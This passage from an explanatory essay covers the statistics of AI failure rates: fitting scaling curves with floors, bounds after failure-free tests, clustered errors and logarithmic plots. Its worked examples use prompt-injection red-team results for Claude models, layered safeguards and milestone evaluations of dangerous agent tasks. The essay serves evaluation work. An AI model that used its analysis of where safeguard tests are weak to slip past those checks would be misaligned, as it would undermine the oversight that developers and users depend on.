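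Wu and Wei also tested whether fitted floors help teams decide what to spend money on. In each of 45 cases, a team had to either collect more labels or move to a larger model to reach a target error, and one option cost at least twice as much as the other. One rule fitted a power law with a floor to the current model's results and called for more labels only if the fitted curve reached the target. It picked the cheaper option in 18 cases, fewer than random guessing would on average. A rule that only checked whether the curve had flattened picked the cheaper option in 26 cases, and the laws that Wu and Wei fitted across several model sizes did so in 33.

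### Rival formulas

A sum of several power laws, such as one for easy cases and one for hard cases, can look like a single power law with a floor. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) works out how such a sum behaves. The paper is about the effort needed to keep a growing model within a safety target, but the same mathematics applies to a failure rate.

At any point on the curve, the slope on logarithmic axes is the average of the terms' slopes, weighted by each term's share of the total. As x grows, this average shifts towards the shallower terms at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the slopes. Variance is never negative, so the curve never gets steeper. A floor is the case in which one term has a slope of exactly zero.

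Some curves bend the other way, or bend more than once. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for these, the broken power law. With a single break, and with c and a as above, it is:

c + a·x^(−b₁)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−(b₂ − b₁)·f)

When x is much smaller than d, the last factor is close to 1 and the part above c falls with exponent b₁. When x is much larger than d, that part falls with exponent b₂. The constant f sets how gradual the change from b₁ to b₂ is. Each further break adds three more constants. If b₂ is zero, the curve levels off even when c is zero, so looking for a floor means checking both b₂ and c.

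Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken power law to results at smaller scales and tested it on larger scales left out of the fit. It gave the best forecast on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the power law with a floor was best on only 4% and 5%. This is good evidence against relying on one simple formula. But a broken power law with one break has six constants, too many to fit to the five levels in the example, and no formula can locate a break beyond the last measurement.

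Held-out results can show which formula forecasts better just beyond the fitted data. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas for language-model loss to low-compute training runs, then compared their forecasts on 112 high-compute runs. The average error was 0.60% for its own formula and almost four times that for the Chinchilla formula. For the rate at which image models name the wrong object, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) found that a formula with a floor consistently had a lower error than one without. That is a reason to include a floor when forecasting the next few sizes, but it does not show that a floor exists, since a sum of power laws would flatten too.

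When several formulas fit about equally well, testers can report the forecasts from all of them, though the range of forecasts will still leave out any formula that nobody tried.

### More trials or a longer range?

Testers who can fund more trials can run them at the levels they have already tested or at a higher one. In the example, the two choices have very different effects. The table shows how far the profile interval for the floor would extend if every new count also fell on curve A.

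| Trials | Total | Upper end of the interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at each of the five levels | 5,000 | 2.4% |
| The same, with 10,000 at x = 100 | 14,000 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 at each of the five levels | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 at each of the five levels and at x = 1,000 | 6,000 | 1.0% |

Running 1,000 trials at x = 1,000 gives better evidence of whether the curve is heading for zero than running 9,000 extra trials at x = 100. If the computing power needed per trial is proportional to x, as it roughly is when x is thinking time, the two options use nearly the same amount, but the first requires grading far fewer answers. It also tests whether the curve continues as expected beyond x = 100, which extra trials at x = 100 cannot do.

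Testers need more trials as the failure rate falls. Curve A predicts only three failures per 1,000 trials at x = 10,000, and even 1,000 trials with no failures would be compatible with a rate of about 0.3%. A floor below the lowest rate testers can measure will remain possible however far they go.

A longer range also improves the estimate of the exponent. Wu and Wei used the truth task to refit their law for model size to every set of consecutive sizes in the Qwen2.5 family. Fits to two models gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model seemed worse. Fits to four models, spanning a factor of about 10 to 15 in size, gave exponents between 0.17 and 0.25. The fit to all seven models gave 0.22.

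Lourie and colleagues show that measurement errors at the ends of the range distort a forecast the most. With an ordinary straight-line fit on logarithmic axes through the example's five levels, a measured rate that is 10% too high at x = 100 raises the forecast at x = 10,000 by about 14%. The same error at x = 10, in the middle of the range, raises it by only 2%.

Carelessly prepared small-scale runs can hide the curve altogether. Lourie and colleagues varied how many training settings they tried for each model size before keeping the best results. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 settings, one that forecast poorly with 64, and an accurate one with 256. A safety test could go wrong similarly if, for example, the instructions given to the system suited long thinking times better than short ones.

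### Checking a forecast on held-out levels

Testers can check a forecast by hiding the results from their highest levels, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws to models of up to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make choices about the method, and kept one of 268 million for the final test. Zhao and Ren recommend also looking for a pattern in the errors. If the measured rates are above the curve at every hidden level, and the gap grows from each level to the next, the slope or the floor is wrong, even if each error alone is small enough to be chance.

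Passing the check supports a forecast over a similar distance but gives little evidence about the limit. In the example, both curves would pass if the testers hid the result at x = 100, because 30 failures are compatible with a prediction of either 30 or 33.

The check gives testers a reasonable way to limit how far they forecast. If a curve fitted to data up to x = 10 correctly predicts the result at x = 100, they can refit it with all the data, forecast another tenfold to x = 1,000, and say that they make no claim beyond that. Even this assumes that the next tenfold step resembles the last one, and some correctly measured robustness trends later stopped holding.

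### The case for extrapolating anyway

Some forecasts have held much further beyond the data used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained on particle-physics data and then predicted the loss of five larger ones. The largest used 113 times as much computing power as any model in the fit. All five came within 1% of their predicted loss, and the average error was 0.26%.

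Delphi, a set of open language models from Will Held and the Marin Community, allows a test of extrapolation over an even longer range. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven Delphi training runs, the largest of which used 333 times as much computing power as the largest run used for fitting. The Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average (a nat is the unit in which language-model loss is measured). A plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times more. Careful extrapolation can therefore work over a factor of several hundred in computing power, but the good and bad forecasts used the same data.

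These successes carry over only partly to failure rates. Researchers can measure the loss of one training run very precisely, but a count of 30 failures has a standard error of more than five. Loss is also far from zero at every scale in these studies, so a forecast can be within 1% of the true loss and still be wrong about the floor. Once a failure rate has fallen to 3%, the floor may be the only part of the forecast that matters.

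There is still a good argument for making the forecast, because someone who refuses to extrapolate has to act on some belief about the next level and will usually assume it resembles the last one measured. Wu and Wei compared that assumption with their law. They fitted their law to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, then predicted the error of probes on the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. The larger of these is 24 times the size of the largest model in the fit. The law's predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change.

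A forecast can also settle a decision when the shape of the curve is uncertain. The email company wants a failure rate below 0.1%. It measured 1.2% at 64,000 tokens of thinking and is considering 256,000. The power law without a floor predicts 0.5% at that length, and the one with a floor predicts 0.8%. To reach 0.1%, the failure rate would have to fall with an exponent of about 1.8 between those lengths, more than three times as steep as either curve. The company can be fairly confident that 256,000 tokens will not be enough, even without knowing whether there is a floor.

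## What does a test with no failures show?

If a failure rate keeps falling, testers eventually reach a resource level at which they count no failures. Suppose the email company tries 256,000 tokens of thinking, and the assistant handles 2,000 test emails without obeying any hidden instructions. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the company can't say it has met its target of 0.1%, because an assistant that fails on one email in a thousand has a 14% chance of passing 2,000 in a row.

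### The rule of three

If every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the company's 2,000 emails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in a test of that size would be less than one in 20.

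The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. They recommend it for more than 30 patients, because with fewer, 3/n is noticeably higher than the exact bound. Some software reports about 3.7/n instead, because it computes a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

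Turned round, the formula gives the number of failure-free trials that testers need:

| Failure rate to support | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

A single failure increases the number of trials needed to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740. The company could fix the fault and continue testing, but the trials before the fix tested a different system.

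### Bounds are not estimates

The usual standard error of a failure rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the observed rate is zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a test with 300 harmful prompts about elections. The model responded harmlessly to all but one, or 99.67%. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.66%, which extends above 100%. In Anthropic's chat app, the score was 100%, and the table gives no margin. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after no failures in 300 prompts is 1.0%, three times the rate measured when the model failed on one prompt.

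Using an observed rate of zero in a later calculation can give a badly wrong result. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct, but if it is at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, only 1.7% of positive results are correct, because the condition is so rare.

Combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an assistant has to complete five steps, and testers try each step 300 times without a failure. The 95% upper bound on each step's failure rate is about 1%, so adding the five bounds gives a total of about 5%. The correct 95% bound on the total is still about 1%, because a higher total would almost always have produced at least one failure in the 1,500 trials.

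### The zeros for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic reports no failures in several tests of prompt injection, the kind of attack that the email company tests for. The table gives the bound for each count, assuming the trials were independent.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attacks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, requests answered directly, older attacker | 0 of 369 | 0.81% |
| Coding, requests answered directly, stronger attacker | 0 of 2,826 | 0.11% |
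| Browser use with all safeguards, by scenario | 0 of 110 | 2.7% |

The two coding results cover only the requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. When those answers are counted, the attacks succeeded in 9% of attempts by the older attacker and 57% by the stronger one. Because the filter determines which requests reach Fable 5.1, those requests are not a random sample of the attacks. The 0.11% bound therefore doesn't apply to the model without the filter or to the product that customers use.

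In the browser test, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The 2.7% bound applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. A model that an attacker could break in 1% of such scenarios would still have a 33% chance of showing no failures. The older Fable 5 had one successful attack in the same test, but one against none is no evidence that the newer model is safer with these safeguards.

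Comparing a bound with an estimate would also be a mistake. Fable 5.1's bound of 0.81%, from 369 requests, is more than four times the 0.18% that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 in a computer-use test. That is no reason to think Fable 5.1 is worse, because its number is higher mainly due to the small number of trials.

### Attempts and scenarios

In the computer-use test, the models operated a computer through its screen. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic writes that the difference is "not distinguishable from noise". If the two models were equally robust and the attempts independent, seven successes would split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time.

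The attempts are not independent, though. All 200 attempts in a scenario share the same task and software, so one weakness can help many of them succeed. The five successes against Opus 5 all came in one scenario, which would have had a chance of about 1 in 40,000 if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work. Counting by scenario also reverses the order of the models, because the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two scenarios and against Opus 5 in one.

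Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for data like these. A cluster is a group of trials that share something, such as a scenario. The formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for how similar the results within each cluster are. Apart from a negligible correction, it comes to:

clustered standard error = √(sum of d²) / n

Here n is the total number of attempts, and d is a scenario's successes minus the average per scenario. For Opus 5 the average is 5/14, or 0.36. One scenario is 4.64 above it and thirteen are 0.36 below. The squares add up to 23.2, the square root is 4.82, and dividing by the 2,800 attempts gives 0.17%. The ordinary formula gives 0.08%.

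| Model, with thinking | Successes in 2,800 attempts | Scenarios broken, of 14 | Success rate by attempt | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| Fable 5 | 70 | 6 | 2.50% | 0.30% | 0.77% to 2.2% |

Clustering makes no difference for Fable 5.1, because its two successes fell in different scenarios, but two successes are too few to show a pattern. For Fable 5, the effect of clustering depends on how the 70 successes were spread over six scenarios, and Anthropic gives only the totals. An even spread would give the lower figure, while 65 successes in one scenario would give the higher one.

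This matters for Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 is more robust than Fable 5 in this test. The gap of 2.4 percentage points is eight ordinary standard errors. It is about three clustered standard errors if the successes were spread evenly across scenarios, but only about one if nearly all of them came from a single scenario. With just 14 clusters, even the clustered standard error is a rough estimate.

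Miller found large clustering effects in ordinary benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the unclustered one. The questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Repeated answers to the same question also need clustered standard errors, which the software library *evalci* (2026) computes automatically.

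Clustered standard errors do not help when there are no successes, because every d is then zero. Testers also have to decide which population the bound should describe. If all 2,800 attempts had failed, the upper bound on the average success rate in those 14 scenarios would be 0.11%, provided that repeated attempts in a scenario were independent. For new scenarios of the same kind, the sample is only 14, so the upper bound on the share that an attacker could break within 200 attempts would be 19%.

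Estimating the rate per attempt in new scenarios requires assuming how strongly attempts within a scenario are correlated, because a test with no successes gives no way to estimate that correlation. If it is 0.05, 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 256 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.2%. The same problem affects the 2,826 coding requests, which came from at most 40 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the bound is at least 7.2%.

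### Why testing alone cannot support one in a billion

Engineers ran into the limits of failure-free testing long before language models existed. Aviation rules set a target for critical systems of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

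Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

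Extrapolating from a falling failure curve does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued to the target, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take an average of 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They asked what an observer should expect after a system has run for some time without failing. For an observer with no previous information, the chance that it runs for a further time t is:

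t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. To expect an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would have to watch the system for a billion hours first.

These calculations are less discouraging for language models than for aircraft computers, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for a system that receives inputs infrequently. If it receives one input a day and testers can try one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls to 1.3 years. A large developer could run three million test emails, and may need that many if it has millions of users. But the emails must resemble those in real use, and a grader with a false-alarm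 rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 15,000 answers.

Most tests can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Evidence from outside the test

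One reply is that developers can know more about a system than one test reveals, since products with extremely low failure rates do exist. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback take this approach to tests with no failures. They combine the test result with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people believed before the test.

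Littlewood and Strigini's full formula includes such a prior. In its simplest version, the prior counts as b hours of failure-free running, so after t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours. If an engineer wants that time to be a million hours and can test for only 1,000, the prior must supply the other 999,000. Almost all of the confidence then comes from what the engineer believed before testing, so that belief needs very good evidence.

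A developer's record can provide some evidence that a new product will meet its target. If n earlier products all met the target, and nothing else is known about the method that produced them, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing the target. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody can measure.

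Earlier results are more useful for modest targets. If the email company has 1,000 failure-free trials from a version it considers equivalent, it needs only 1,995 more to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately and calculate how the whole will behave. Anthropic protects some products with two safeguards, one that inspects what the model reads and another that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each safeguard misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. But if all the misses come from the hardest tenth of attacks, and each safeguard independently misses 10% of those, 1 attack in 1,000 gets through, even though each safeguard still misses 1% overall.

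In experiments with software written separately by several teams, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs were hard for every team. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because doing so would take as many trials as testing the whole system.

A mathematical proof does not require a huge sample, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining all these kinds of evidence would raise confidence somewhat, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Their argument is strongest for the most extreme targets, and a failure-free test can still be useful to a company whose target is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

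### Searching where failures are likely

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly every trial passes. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 99.999% reliability, or "five nines". Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring this rate with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about ten million random trials.

Researchers tested models on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, using about 100,000 versions of each problem, and found that failures clustered around particular values. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, about 82% of the failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. Their method identifies which values cause failures and tests them more often. It then weights each failure by the input's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. This technique,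 called importance sampling, corrects for testing hard inputs more often.

Oversampling inputs that are likely to cause failures can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 1% of inputs contain a troublesome value, and testers raise their share of the test to half. A failure on one of these inputs then counts as 0.02 of a failure, and a failure on any other input counts as 1.98. If the troublesome inputs cause 98% of all failures, the testers need about 17 times fewer trials for the same precision. If they cause 80%, the reduction is only 2.4 times, because the few failures elsewhere carry large weights and make the estimate noisy.

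Kim and colleagues' results vary in the same way. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but gave almost no gain on another, where the model failed more often and its failures were more evenly spread. The method also measured differences that are hard to see in an ordinary score. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both more than 99.9% accurate, but the first failed 0.025% of the time and the second 0.061%.

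The method uses failures already found to choose where to search for more, so it needs some to start with. When a million trials produced none, Kim and colleagues instead used the exact upper bound on the failure rate, 0.00053% at 99% confidence. They also knew the full range of inputs, which is realistic for a maths problem with blanks to fill in but not for emails from strangers.

### Proving that the rate is above zero

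*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a lower bound on a model's rate of harmful responses to a fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The researchers search for harmful responses to the prompt and add up their probabilities. The true rate must be at least that sum, even if the search missed some harmful responses, so this lower bound doesn't have the 5% chance of being wrong that a 95% confidence bound has.

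For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, random sampling found no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of such responses. With the same amount of computation, the search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million, which rules out a rate of exactly zero. The upper bound is about 80,000 times the lower bound, so the range is too wide for a release decision.

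The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In that experiment, a response counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list, so the bound applies only to the chance of producing one of those terms. The experiments cover single prompts and small models, and the method does not yet give a bound for the mix of prompts that users send.

### Failure-free tests of tasks with several steps

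Some dangerous tasks have so many steps that an AI agent would almost never complete the whole task in a test. Evaluators can divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what having no successes at any milestone implies about an agent that can keep trying.

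One reanalysis uses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If the milestones are equally hard, 40 failures in a row mean, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of passing each one is at most 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in succession is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

For the same test record, the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it can make 185 attempts at individual milestones while its chance of finishing the task stays below 1%. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, it can make only 10.

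Both limits assume that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this. An agent might learn from its failures or find a route around a milestone. Its attempts might also share a hidden cause of success. If some condition held in 8.8% of real cases and made the agent succeed at every milestone, the agent would finish the task 8.8% of the time, but multiplying the milestone rates would give a chance of 1 in 16,600.

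## What do logarithmic axes show, and what do they hide?

Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Either axis of a failure curve can be linear or logarithmic, and the choice can make the same results look like steady progress or like progress that ended long ago.

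### One set of results on four plots

These invented results follow the curve 1% + 32%·x^(−0.5), which has a floor at 1%.

| Resource x | Failure rate | Fall since the previous level | Extra resource needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | | |
| 4 | 17% | 16 points | 3 |
| 16 | 9% | 8 points | 12 |
| 64 | 5% | 4 points | 48 |
| 256 | 3% | 2 points | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 1 point | 768 |

Each step takes four times as much extra resource as the previous step and lowers the failure rate by half as much. The extra resource needed to lower the rate by one percentage point therefore rises eightfold per step, from about 0.2 units to 768.

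When both axes are linear, the first four results fall in the leftmost sixteenth of the plot, and the curve drops almost vertically before running nearly flat. This plot is good for judging how much a fixed amount of extra resource would lower the failure rate. At 1,000 units, for example, another 100 would lower it by less than 0.05 percentage points. But the long flat stretch makes the curve look as if it has reached a floor of about 3%, when the true floor is about 1%.

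A logarithmic resource axis spaces the six levels evenly, so the curve slopes down gently. This makes it easy to see how many points the failure rate falls with each fourfold increase, but also easy to forget that the last increase added 256 times as much of the resource as the first. The curve's flattening is also poor evidence of a floor, because without the floor the curve would be one point lower everywhere and have exactly the same shape. The same is true on the plot with two linear axes.

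If only the failure axis is logarithmic, exponential decay becomes a straight line, so this is the plot to use for checking whether a failure rate falls exponentially, as it would with independent retries. The invented results fall steeply and then level off, so they don't follow exponential decay towards zero. A power law with no floor also bends on this plot, so the bend alone doesn't show that the failure rate has a floor.

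A plain power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a bend means that the curve isn't a plain power law. The invented curve bends because its exponent, measured between neighbouring levels, shrinks from 0.48 to 0.46, 0.42, 0.37 and finally 0.29. But it still looks almost straight, and the best straight line through the six points accounts for 99.3% of the variation in the logarithm of the failure rate. Extending that line to a million units gives a predicted failure rate of 0.11%, about a tenth of the true 1.03%.

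### Ord's critique of the logarithmic resource axis

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it plotted accuracy on a school maths competition against computing power on a logarithmic axis. The results rose in a nearly straight line. The philosopher Toby Ord criticises such plots in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power again, so the line looked like steady progress while the computing power needed rose exponentially. Ord adds that running a model many times and keeping its best answer produces a similar line over the middle of the range. The shape therefore doesn't show whether o1 does better than brute force.

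His main example is a plot of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The results for o3 were far above those for o1, but also much further to the right. The most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much computing power as the cheapest o1, and spent about $3,000 on a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, so the plot did not show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from higher spending.

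The same results look less impressive as failure rates. The cheaper version of o3 failed on about 24% of the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a version using 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%, which means it failed on 12.5%. That increase in computing power did not quite halve the failure rate, and it spans only a little over two powers of ten on a logarithmic axis.

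The usual defence of logarithmic axes is that no other axis works when the resource spans many orders of magnitude. On a linear axis long enough to include the expensive o3 result, the cheap one would fall within the first 0.6% of the width. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), a survey of misleading charts, notes that a linear axis hides the pattern in exponential data and that a logarithmic axis misleads readers who look only at the curve. A large multiple of a small cost can also be affordable. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent, 172 times as much is still only 17 cents. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) similarly attributes the enthusiasm for scaling partly to how much more companies could still afford to spend.

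Ord is right about what the logarithmic axis conceals. That is a reason to print the costs beside the curve rather than switch to a linear axis, which would make most of these results unreadable.

Costs also change over time, which a single curve can't show. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the practical burden depends on both the exponent and how efficiently developers use physical computing power. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

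Ord expected a thousandfold drop in cost to take about five years, but the cost of reaching o3's score fell much faster. Eighteen months after his essay, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) listed a score of 89.0% at two cents per task. His description of the o3 results was still accurate, but a cost taken from a curve applies only to one system at one date.

### The cost of halving the failure rate

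Under a plain power law, the failure rate is a·x^(−b). Multiplying the resource by m multiplies the failure rate by m^(−b). To divide the failure rate by r, the developer therefore needs m^b = r, which gives:

m = r^(1/b)

With r = 2, this is Zhao and Ren's factor of 2^(1/b). A hundredfold cut takes 100^(1/b) times the resource.

| Exponent b | To halve the failure rate | To cut it tenfold | To cut it a hundredfold |
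|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 10^20 times |

The multiple of the resource needed to halve the failure rate does not depend on a, the height of the curve. If a developer finds a method that cuts the failure rate by a third at every level of the resource, the next halving still requires the same multiple of the resource as before.

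Ord applies this calculation to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models. The loss fell with computing power at an exponent of only 0.05, so halving the loss took 2^20 (about a million) times as much computing power. The axes of the published plot were stretched to fit the data, so the line runs down from one corner to the other and the loss seems to fall fast. The line's angle on the page doesn't show how fast the loss fell.

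Because b is in the denominator, a small uncertainty in it produces a large uncertainty in the required model size. Wu and Wei's fits to four model sizes gave exponents of 0.17 to 0.25, so halving a probe's error could require a model 16 to 59 times as large.

If the curve has a floor c, halving a failure rate of p means reducing the part above the floor from p − c to p/2 − c. The cost becomes:

m = ((p − c) / (p/2 − c))^(1/b)

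In the invented results, halving the failure rate from 33% takes 4.3 times as much of the resource. Halving it from 9% takes 5.2 times as much, from 5% 7.1 times, and from 3% 16 times. No amount is enough to halve it from 2%, because that would reach the 1% floor. This rising multiple is easier to notice than a slight bend in a line. It doesn't prove there is a floor, because the multiple also rises when hard cases improve slowly.

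### Missing tick values and lines that look straight

If a logarithmic resource axis has no tick values, readers can't tell how much more of the resource each halving of the failure rate takes. Suppose a line falls from 40% to 10% across the width of a plot, which is two halvings. If the resource grows 16-fold over that width, each halving takes four times as much. If it grows a millionfold, each takes a thousand times as much, but the plot looks the same. OpenAI left the numbers off the axes of its o1 plots, and its robustness study also has unlabelled compute axes. Epoch AI gives the missing numbers as one reason to distrust Ord's estimates of how o1's performance grew with training, which he based on the slopes of those plots.

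A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, even when the axes are labelled. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) call it a "necessary but by no means sufficient condition". When they drew samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (one where the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve), all three looked roughly straight on such axes. They studied how often events of different sizes occur, such as earthquakes or power cuts, rather than how a failure rate changes with a resource, but a straight line can mislead in the same way.

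Clauset and colleagues then tested 24 real datasets that people had suspected of following power laws. Seven clearly did not, and the other 17 were compatible with one. The power law was a good fit with no plausible rival in only one of those 17, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They also warn that a straight line can account for most of the variation in data that do not follow a power law, as it does for the invented results. Some of their datasets contain many thousands of observations, but a failure curve often has only five or six points, so a straight line through it is even weaker evidence of a power law.

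### Zeros and error bars

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. Matplotlib's *Log scale*, part of the manual for a popular plotting library, describes two ways to handle a test that produced no failures. The software can leave the point out or replace zero with a small positive number. Matplotlib's *API Changes in 2.1.1* lists replacement as the new default.

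Suppose the testers add a seventh level to the invented results, at 4,096 units, but can run only 100 trials there. The true failure rate is 1.5%, so they have a 22% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none and the software replaces the zero with a tiny number, the line drops off the bottom of the plot, as if the failure rate had collapsed. But the 95% upper bound after 100 trials without a failure is about 3%, which is higher than the 2% measured at the previous level, so the result is no evidence of improvement.

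Fitting a curve to a replaced zero is worse, because the exponent then depends on a number that the testers made up. The exponent over the last step is 2.2 if they replace the zero with 0.1%, and 3.8 if they replace it with 0.01%.

Leaving zeros out creates the opposite problem, because the failure rate can appear to level off while it is still falling. In a test of 1,000 trials, the lowest observed failure rate above zero is 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.01%, about 90% of such tests will find no failures. The remaining tests will average 0.105%, about ten times the true rate. As the true rate falls further, the points that remain on the plot stay near 0.1%.

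Error bars become lopsided at low rates. For two failures in 2,000 trials, the measured rate is 0.1% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%. On a linear axis, the upper arm of the error bar is three times as long as the lower one. On a logarithmic axis, the lower arm is longer, because the lower limit is one eighth of the measured rate and the upper limit is less than four times the rate. If the testers use the common shortcut of two standard errors on each side, the lower limit falls below zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so the software has to cut off the arm or leave out the bar.

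### What readers make of each scale

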